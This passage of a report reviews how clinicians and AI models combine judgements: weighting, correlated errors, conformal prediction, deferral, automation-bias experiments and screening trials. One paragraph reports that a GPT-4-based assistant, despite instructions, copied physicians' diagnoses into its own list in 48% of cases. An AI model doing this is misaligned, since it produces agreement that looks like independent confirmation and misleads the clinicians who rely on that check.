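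Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose the team always accepts an answer that the clinician and the model agree on. It is then more accurate than either of them alone if and only if the clinician is right more than half the time when overruling the model, and the model is right more than half the time when the clinician switches to its answer.

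The first condition is hard to meet when the model is good. A clinician who overruled this model at random would be right only 12% of the time, so reaching 50% takes skill at finding its errors. Noise in the data makes the condition easier to meet, but only if the clinician knows which patients are affected. If a faulty blood analyser leaves the model right for only 40% of the affected patients, overruling it for all of them would be right 60% of the time.

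A hospital that knows only the two overall accuracy figures, 88% and 82%, can do no better than follow the model every time, which makes its team exactly as accurate as the model. Campagner and colleagues cite a more general proof that a rule based only on overall accuracy cannot normally produce a gain.

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies. In three of them, clinicians working with the model did better than either alone. In the other four, by their count, the clinicians kept their own answer in about three-quarters of their disagreements with the model and were right in only 43% of those cases. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it, but their counts fit Meehl's complaint better, since these clinicians overruled the model too often.

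### The best weights for two estimates

Numbers are easier to combine than yes/no answers because an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low. Suppose a model and a clinician each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of the errors, σ, is 1 day for the model (M) and 1.5 days for the clinician (C). If the model's estimate has a weight of w and the clinician's has a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

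w²σ_M² + (1 − w)²σ_C²

The variance is lowest where its slope with respect to w, 2wσ_M² − 2(1 − w)σ_C², equals zero. Solving for w gives:

w = σ_C² / (σ_M² + σ_C²)

Each estimate is therefore weighted in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. With these weights, the combined variance is σ_M²σ_C² / (σ_M² + σ_C²). In the example, the model's weight w is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.83 days. Adding the clinician's estimate therefore reduces the model's error, even though the clinician is less accurate than the model.

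Now suppose noise in the patient data raises the standard deviation of the model's errors to 2 days, while the clinician's stays at 1.5.

| Model's error | Weight on the model | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.69 | 0.83 days |
| 2 days, with new weights | 0.36 | 1.20 days |
| 2 days, with the old weights | 0.69 | 1.46 days |

With the old weights, the team is barely better than the clinician alone, and at a model error of 2.1 days it would be worse. With new weights, the team still does much better than the clinician alone, because even a noisy estimate contains some information. When the data get worse, a doctor who has learned from months of good predictions to rely on a model is in the situation shown in the bottom row.

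A network can do some of this reweighting itself. The one built by Gong and colleagues gives less weight to more uncertain types of data. But on the original data, before they added noise, removing the part that estimates each type's uncertainty lowered the AUC for predicting death only from 0.923 to 0.919.

### Errors that both share

The weights above are the best ones only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that both the model and the clinician rely on the same false laboratory value, which shifts both of their estimates by S days. If their other errors are e_M and e_C, the combined error is:

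w(S + e_M) + (1 − w)(S + e_C) = S + we_M + (1 − w)e_C

The two weights have to add up to 1, or the combined estimate would be wrong even when both people's numbers were right, so the full shift remains whatever the value of w. If S varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1 day, the lowest possible combined error is √(0.69 + 1) = 1.30 days instead of 0.83. Asking ten more doctors who read the same laboratory value could reduce the 0.69 but not the 1, although another blood sample could remove the shift.

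Partly shared errors also reduce the benefit. If the model's error is 1 day and the clinician's is 1.5 days, the best weight for the clinician falls to zero once the correlation between their errors reaches 1/1.5, or 0.67. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that there is also a limit on the correlation when a person and a model choose between answers according to their confidence. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found in forecasting tests that current models don't naturally meet its conditions for a gain, and that prompts designed to make the models err differently from people did little to help.

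Shared errors matter most when a clinician treats agreement as confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

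The second figure falls sharply if some false alarms have a common cause. Suppose one in ten of the doctor's false alarms comes from a false laboratory value that also triggers a false alarm from the model. When both flag a patient, the chance of disease is then 31%. If half of the doctor's false alarms are shared in this way, the chance is only 9%, hardly more than after a single flag. In both cases, a doctor who assumes the errors are independent would put the chance at 83%.

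Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They measure overlap as the share of the model's information that the clinician already has, and work out what happens when a clinician ignores it. When the overlap is small, the model's advice still helps such a clinician. When it is moderate, a weak model makes the clinician's decisions worse, and only a much more accurate one improves them. When it is large, the hospital always does better using the clinician or the model alone, whichever is better, than using the two together.

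A clinician who combined the information perfectly could never do worse by seeing the model's prediction, because they could always ignore it. The harm in these calculations comes from counting the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays about the same as models improve, unless the models get new kinds of information. A more accurate model that uses the same chart as the doctor may therefore add less than its accuracy suggests. The woman's hot forehead is useful because it gives the doctor information that isn't in the chart.

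### Confidence scores and ensembles

Since no fixed weighting of clinician and model suits every patient, developers have looked for signals that a particular prediction is unreliable. The simplest is the network's confidence. A predicted risk of 97% or 3% counts as confident, but 55% does not.

Pazzani, Murphy and colleagues (1994), in *Trading off coverage for accuracy in forecasts*, let a network classify breast cancer patients only when its highest output exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold left more patients unclassified but made the network more accurate on the rest. They suggested that such methods mostly classify typical patients and leave out unusual ones. They considered their results on blood sugar records from people with diabetes only partly successful.

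Confidence can remain high when the data are wrong because it measures how far a patient's score is from the boundary between two decisions. It doesn't measure whether the inputs are correct or whether the network was trained on similar ones. In the simplified model B, which gives one input a weight of 5, an error can even raise confidence. If the woman's correct z is 0.1, her predicted risk is 52%, which is almost maximally uncertain. If that input is one standard deviation too high, z rises to 5.1 and the predicted risk to 99.4%.

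Absurd input values can produce the most confident predictions. Far from the training data, the network's units stop switching on or off as the input grows, so z usually keeps rising or falling in a straight line. Converting z to a probability then gives a number very close to 1 or 0.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task with different random starting weights or different samples of patients. The networks learn similar predictions for the kinds of patients that were plentiful in training, but their predictions tend to differ where there were few or no such patients, because they depend more on chance. A wide spread in the predictions is therefore a useful warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data.

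Disagreement among networks is unlikely to reveal a false value that looks ordinary. Five networks might all put the woman's risk between 29% and 33%, because they all receive 36.0 °C and were trained on thousands of patients with that temperature. Their agreement is little evidence that the temperature is correct, just as agreement between a doctor and a model is little evidence that a laboratory result they both used is correct.

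### Conformal prediction

Confidence scores carry no guarantee, but conformal prediction provides one by measuring the model's errors on past patients. Suppose a hospital sets aside 99 patients whom the model did not train on and whose length of stay is already known. It calculates the size of the model's error for each patient and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 1.64 days, the hospital reports each new prediction as a range from 1.64 days below the model's estimate to 1.64 days above it. The range will contain the true length of stay for at least 90% of new patients on average.

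For a diagnosis, the method produces a list of possible conditions. For each of the 99 patients, the hospital calculates 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, and again takes the 90th smallest value. If this is 0.7, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 50% for a heart attack, 35% for angina and 15% for pneumonia gets a list containing heart attack and angina. The hospital can let the model handle patients with a single diagnosis on their list and send the others to a clinician.

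The guarantee holds for any model, but only if new patients and their data resemble the 99. If noise later doubles the spread of the model's errors, as in the weighting example, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the same range of 1.64 days contains the true outcome for only 59% of patients, though the reported range looks no different. Once the true outcomes of recent patients are known, recalculating the range with their data restores the 90%.

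Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over patients. If one patient in 20 had a wrong value, a method could reach 90% coverage overall while covering 92% of the patients with correct data and 52% of those with a wrong value.

### Checks for unusual inputs

Another approach is to check the data before the model uses them. Limits on single values miss plausible errors such as the false potassium of 6.5. Software can catch more errors by also checking whether the values fit together.

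For example, haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells occupy) normally rise and fall together. Suppose two such results follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.8. A patient whose results are x and y standard deviations from the average has a squared distance of:

D² = (x² − 2 × 0.8xy + y²) / (1 − 0.8²)

If both results are 1.5 above average, D² is 2.5, and about 29% of patients are at least that unusual. If one is 1.5 above average and the other 1.5 below, D² is 22.5, which only about one patient in 77,000 would reach. Neither result would look suspicious alone, but the combination suggests that one of them is wrong. The check fails if a single fault shifts both results in the way they usually vary together, as when intravenous fluid dilutes the sample.

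Software can also compare a result with the patient's previous one, except on a first visit. A weight of 170 kg is possible, but not for someone who weighed 70 kg last week. The same comparison can reveal another patient's results in the record if the two patients differ enough.

None of these checks would reliably catch the woman's 36.0 °C. It is a common temperature, and a fast heart rate alongside it could have many causes other than an unrecorded fever. A hospital could notice that 36.0 appears far too often across its patients, as it did in Oxford. That would reveal that staff habitually enter 36.0 without taking a temperature, but it wouldn't identify which patients had gone unmeasured.

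An unusual value may also be correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain a wrong value, and a check flags 60 of these along with 2% of the correct records. The check flags 258 records, 198 of them correct, and many of those will belong to very sick patients. Repeating the flagged measurements is safer than deleting them, but it takes staff time, and 77% of the repeats would only confirm the original value.

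### Learned deferral

With the methods described so far, someone must choose how uncertain the model has to be before a clinician takes over. In learned deferral, software learns when to hand over from past cases that include the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer. A well-known example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented as a way to decide when a model should defer to a clinician in a hypothetical medical setting. One of its inputs is the model's confidence score (Analytics India Magazine).

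CoDoC finds the ranges of the model's scores in which clinicians have been more accurate than the model. If that range were 0.2 to 0.6, for example, it would send patients with those scores to a clinician and accept the model's answer for everyone else. This improves on a fixed confidence threshold, because the model may be more accurate than the clinician even when its confidence is low. In a test on British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two human readers with a third to settle disagreements, and missed no more cancers.

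If a doctor reviews every case with a score between 0.2 and 0.6, the 62-year-old woman's case would go to a doctor, because her score is 0.31. But if a data error lowered a patient's score from 0.80 to 0.10, the model would still decide that case. The rule is based on how the model's accuracy varied with its scores in the past. New noise changes that relationship, so the rule needs to be updated, just as the weights do.

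Theorists have since found limits to deferral as well. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general, so practical systems have to use approximations. They also note that deferral uses only one of the two judgements. In the hospital-stay example, always choosing the better estimator gives an error of 1 day, while the weighted average gives an error of 0.83 days.

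Some newer systems based on language models send guidance to the clinician along with the case. This lets the clinician use the model's information, but the clinician's judgement is no longer independent of the model's, so a false value that distorted the model's output can also mislead the clinician.

A hospital can partly protect itself against confident errors by sending clinicians a random sample of the cases that the rule would leave to the model. Suppose the model is normally wrong in 2% of these cases and new noise raises this to 4%. Among 500 sampled patients, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 20, an increase that chance alone would seldom produce. The clinicians would have to judge these patients without seeing the model's answer, and they would need information beyond the record that the model used.

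## Experiments on whether clinicians catch a model's errors

Clinicians who overrule a model improve on it only if they are right more often than not when they disagree with it. Researchers can test this by deciding in advance which of the model's recommendations will be wrong, but few have done so. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found only two that measured how often clinicians agreed with incorrect AI advice.

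Whether a clinician can catch an error depends on where the evidence against it is. The 62-year-old woman's hot forehead shows that her recorded temperature is wrong, but if the laboratory had swapped her blood sample with another patient's, examining her might not reveal the mistake. In most of the experiments below, researchers made up the wrong advice and left the patient's data intact, so the clinicians had correct evidence to check the advice against.

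### A heart-sound AI that fails in stages

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for every sound. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that more were wrong in each successive block of ten sounds. In the last block all ten were wrong, and the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a fault.

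| Block | AI correct | False alarms | Abnormal sounds missed | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | Above 60%, but below their unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | Above 50%, but below their unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58% |

Half of the physicians classified each sound before they saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. The accuracy of their first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the sounds did not become noticeably harder, and the mismatched pictures probably did little harm by themselves. The fall from 81% to 58% came mainly from the advice. Physicians caught some of the AI's errors but accepted enough of the others that they would have done better without its advice.

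Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported it.

The physicians did not learn the correct answers during the experiment, so their main clue to the AI's errors was how often it disagreed with them. Suppose a physician classifies about 80% of the sounds correctly without help and makes errors independently of the AI. The two would disagree on about 2.6 of the ten sounds in the first block, 4.4 in the second, 5 in the third and 8 in the last. A physician who already disagrees with a working AI on about a quarter of the sounds can easily attribute a few more disagreements to difficult sounds, but eight in ten is much harder to explain that way. A physician who realised that the AI was wrong every time in the last block could have scored 100% there by reversing its recommendations.

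Cognitive forcing makes clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the model's, which is meant to stop the model's answer from shaping how they interpret the evidence. It did not help in this experiment. In the last block, physicians who classified the sound before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

That gap is little more than one sound in ten. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of judging first in that block that runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. Cognitive forcing may therefore have done no harm, but a large benefit is unlikely. Some of these physicians must have recorded the right answer and then changed it.

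Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate. But over the whole experiment, confidence in the final answers and trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount, about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for their explanation is thin.

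The study covers one task, and 18 of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI went from nearly perfect to always wrong within 40 sounds, in the same order each time. A real fault might be subtler and last for months, which would make it harder to notice. But a doctor in a clinic could also examine the patient or order an ultrasound of the heart.

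### Wrong labels and the evidence against them

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, that provided the feedback the heart-sound study lacked. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

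The classification was wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment the drug worked fairly well, and in the second it had no effect. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
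| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.91 and 0.95 for the decision to treat, and 0.70 and 0.69 for the ratings. Cohen's d here is the average difference between the two groups of patients divided by the standard deviation of that difference across physicians. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

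The physicians' treatment decisions made the AI's incorrect labels seem accurate. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and 17 "less sensitive" patients, of whom 12 recovered, a rate of 70% in both groups. But when untreated patients are included, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered and only 14 of the others. A physician who looked only at the number of recoveries would have thought the AI was right, but the five fewer recoveries among "less sensitive" patients were harm caused by withholding a drug that worked.

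In the second experiment, the average physician left 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same rate as with the drug. That was good evidence that the drug did nothing, yet the physicians still rated it close to "moderately effective" for this group.

A single physician could not have been certain, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone typically makes the recovery rates differ by about 14 percentage points. But such differences favour each group equally often, so they cannot explain why more than a hundred physicians leaned towards the AI's labels on average.

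The experiments are weaker evidence about AI in particular, because wrong labels from any source might have misled the physicians as much. All the physicians received labels, and none received them from a colleague. In an earlier version of the experiment, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public who were not told that the classification came from an AI. The physicians' attitudes to AI also had no significant effect on whom they treated.

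The physicians also knew nothing about the patients except the label and the outcome. They might have relied less on the label if they had seen a medical history or a test result.

### Experience and explanations

Earlier experiments had found that experience partly protects clinicians against a model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each X-ray. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

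| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

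A study that tracked radiologists' eye movements helps explain such errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity was 71%, but 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The AI's answer apparently influenced where they searched, so some of them may never have examined the evidence against it.

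Developers often propose that a model's predictions should come with explanations, such as highlighting on the part of an image that most affected the output. McKnight's Senior Living describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea with 457 clinicians. The clinicians read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw three predictions from an ordinary model and three from a systematically biased one.

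The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations, according to Healthcare Dive. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians can see from a picture where the model found its evidence, but not whether it interpreted that evidence correctly.

Explanations also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The prediction helped, but the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant.

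### Clinicians who ignore correct advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists (a different group from the 223 physicians above) to classify 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They report in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) that accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

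The dermatologists resisted the AI's bad advice mainly because they resisted nearly all of its advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of them. In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the correct answer in 487 and abandoned it in 82. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of 5,352. If the dermatologists had taken the AI's answer in all these cases, accuracy would have risen by about 15 percentage points.

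*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found that cardiologists' diagnoses changed little when they had an AI's help, especially among the most experienced. The AI identified every case of severe narrowing of the aortic valve, while the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of these cases without it. With its help, they agreed with each other more and finished their reports faster.

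Experience therefore protects against a bad model but can reduce the benefit of a good one. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a test of an AI for eye disease, trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions when the AI's leading suggestion differed, and experts changed 42.6%. Because the AI was accurate, participants who resisted its advice were more often wrong than right. Of all the decisions that participants left unchanged, 19.5% were errors that the AI's advice would have corrected, and only 3.5% were cases where they had rightly resisted a wrong suggestion.

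### When teams beat their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and other fields. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations and is positive when the human-AI team did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
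| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the team did better on average than either alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the team with 90%. In another, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the team with 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

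This is only partly encouraging for noisy data, which can make a model less accurate than the clinician. In the heart-sound study, the physicians were better than the AI in the last three blocks, but the team still did worse than the physicians did alone, probably because the AI had started well and was presented as 96% accurate. In most experiments the AI's accuracy stays the same throughout, so people have no change to detect.

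Learning may matter more than this average suggests. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that only 10 of the 74 published studies gave participants the correct answers as they went along. When participants received both explanations and feedback, human–AI teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. With explanations but no feedback, teams tended to do worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31).

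None of these studies randomly assigned feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference. The result from Vinas and colleagues also shows that feedback on outcomes alone may not be enough. Their physicians learned what happened to every patient but not what would have happened under the other decision, which is also how feedback works in a hospital.

### Judging before seeing the answer

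A study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University gives better support for cognitive forcing. Nearly 800 people used an AI to diagnose skin conditions. According to his department's account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), primary care physicians stayed about as accurate when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a fluent explanation. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced physicians did. Both physicians and members of the public deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own.

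The physicians' resilience is an important positive result, but they are hard to compare with the public because the two groups did different tasks. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* explains that the public judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had to list the possible diagnoses.

Whether deferring to the AI does harm depends on how good it is. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested two ways for physicians to work with a version of GPT-4 on written cases. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis first. Another 43 physicians gave their own analysis first, then passed it to the AI and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could produce a summary that showed where the two analyses agreed and differed, with a critique of each proposed diagnosis.

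Physicians scored 75% without the AI, 85% when they saw its analysis before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it usually helped. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit when physicians used an ordinary version of the model, which suggests that the structured exchange helped.

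The 75% came from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the AI second, so some of their later gain may have come from looking at the case again. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial measures the benefit of good advice and provides little evidence about whether physicians resist bad advice.

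Letting the clinician go first also had an unexpected drawback, because the AI began to copy the clinician's diagnoses. Despite instructions to ignore the physician's three diagnoses, the AI included all of them in its own list in 48% of sampled cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Agreement produced this way does not confirm the physician's diagnoses. A hospital could avoid both problems by having the AI analyse the case without seeing the clinician's answer, then withholding the AI's result until the clinician has committed to a diagnosis.

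### Showing how reliable the model is

Clinicians could overrule a model more selectively if they knew which of its predictions were doubtful. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to show people which predictions to doubt. Its 272 participants were members of the public, not clinicians, and predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Some participants had help from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

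| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI was 80% accurate overall | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the displays in the bottom two rows led to significantly better results than having no AI. Showing the AI's overall accuracy did not help much because it is the same for every case, so it can't indicate which predictions to reject. Accuracy for similar people varies between cases, and showing it added about 1.4 correct answers out of 40. Showing confidence scores helped about as much. With either display, the teams scored slightly above the AI's 80%.

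For four of the AI's eight errors, the researchers chose cases in which the display showed a lower figure than usual, and participants followed the wrong prediction less often than people who saw only the prediction. For the other four, the display was misleadingly high, and participants followed the wrong prediction more often.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing physicians how the model performed on similar past cases. The original results don't support its claim that this was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". In those cases, participants who saw the model's accuracy for similar people followed the wrong advice slightly less than those who saw a confidence score, but the difference was not significant. Both groups followed it more than those who saw neither.

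False patient data could produce this kind of misleading display. For the 62-year-old woman, software would look up the model's accuracy for patients with a temperature of 36.0 °C instead of patients with a fever. That accuracy figure might be high but would have little relevance to her.

Clinicians can check similar cases more directly if they see the cases themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes a system that shows clinicians chest X-rays from cases with the same diagnosis the AI proposes, so they can compare them with the patient's X-ray. The system raised clinicians' accuracy, most of all for radiologists who were unsure of their decision.

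A model can also withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), 259 clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% with inaccurate predictions and 64% when told that the AI had abstained. Abstaining therefore prevented most of the drop in accuracy, but the clinicians also missed more diagnoses when the AI abstained, perhaps because they took this to mean that nothing was wrong. The method also depends on detecting which predictions are unreliable, which the model often can't do when a false value looks normal.

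### Invented errors and noisy data

In the heart-sound study, a physician could hear the murmur the AI had supposedly missed. With a mislabelled blood sample or an oximeter that reads too high, the clinician often has only the same false value as the model. If physicians miss errors they could have caught by listening, they are unlikely to do better when the evidence in front of them seems to confirm the error.

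Suppose errors in the data make 100 predictions wrong, and the patient or the record contains signs of the error in 40 of these cases. If clinicians reject the wrong advice in 58% of those 40, as in the last block of heart sounds, they correct about 23 predictions. Better training or cognitive forcing could raise this to at most 40, apart from lucky guesses. Catching the other 60 would require repeating a measurement or checking the data.

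Some visible errors are easy to catch because the clinician can read the correct information in the text. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual definition of a fever. One physician pointed this out, and the AI corrected itself.

The experiments may also underestimate what clinicians can do at the bedside, where they can talk to the patient, compare today's results with yesterday's or repeat a test. Clinicians can also sometimes see that data are noisy, which gives them a reason to trust the model less that they don't have when an experiment uses invented advice. A radiologist, for example, can see that a scan is blurred.

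However, the errors planted in these experiments were far more common than a good model's errors would be. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's study came from the biased model. If a model is wrong for one patient in 50, a clinician has little reason to expect an error for the next patient and may check less carefully. Ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust in the mammography experiment, and a hospital model might give hundreds in a row.

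Researchers could test the effect of noise directly by adding errors to real patient records, running a real model on the corrupted records and showing its predictions to clinicians. Half of the clinicians would see the correct records and the other half the corrupted ones. The difference in how many wrong predictions the two groups caught would measure how much clinicians' ability to catch them depends on seeing uncorrupted data.

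## Clinician oversight in trials, hospitals and law

In most of the experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers planted the errors. Trials in routine care compare patients whose clinicians have a model with patients whose clinicians don't, so the results reflect whatever data errors occur in ordinary work. Three large trials each divided the work between clinician and AI differently.

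### An AI that sorts mammograms

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

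The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. A high rate suggests that screening is missing cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

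| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the AI system was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the system passed. The confidence interval is too wide to conclude that the system reduced interval cancers. The system reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

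With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates amount to about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 or so would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them (overdiagnosis) raised the measured sensitivity without helping the women. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more likely to stay harmless, so overdiagnosis is probably not the main explanation. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

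MASAI is the best evidence that a model and clinicians can share work safely. It doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI, because cancers that only the radiologist found and cancers that only the AI found count toward the same total. The researchers compared sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer, but not by image quality. Image quality could matter a great deal, because input noise can remove a human check from the patients who need it. If blur lowers a mammogram's score from 10 to 6, for example, the woman loses her second radiologist.

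A software update can also change who gets a second reader. The comparison of model versions found that an older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and a newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers with only one reader would fall from about 13% to 6.5%.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

In MASAI the AI scored every mammogram, but in the TRICORDER trial general practitioners decided when to use the AI. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British practices. Ninety-six of them, with 701,933 registered patients, received AI stethoscopes and training, and 109 continued with usual care. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-lead ECG, and three algorithms then give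 a yes/no result for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

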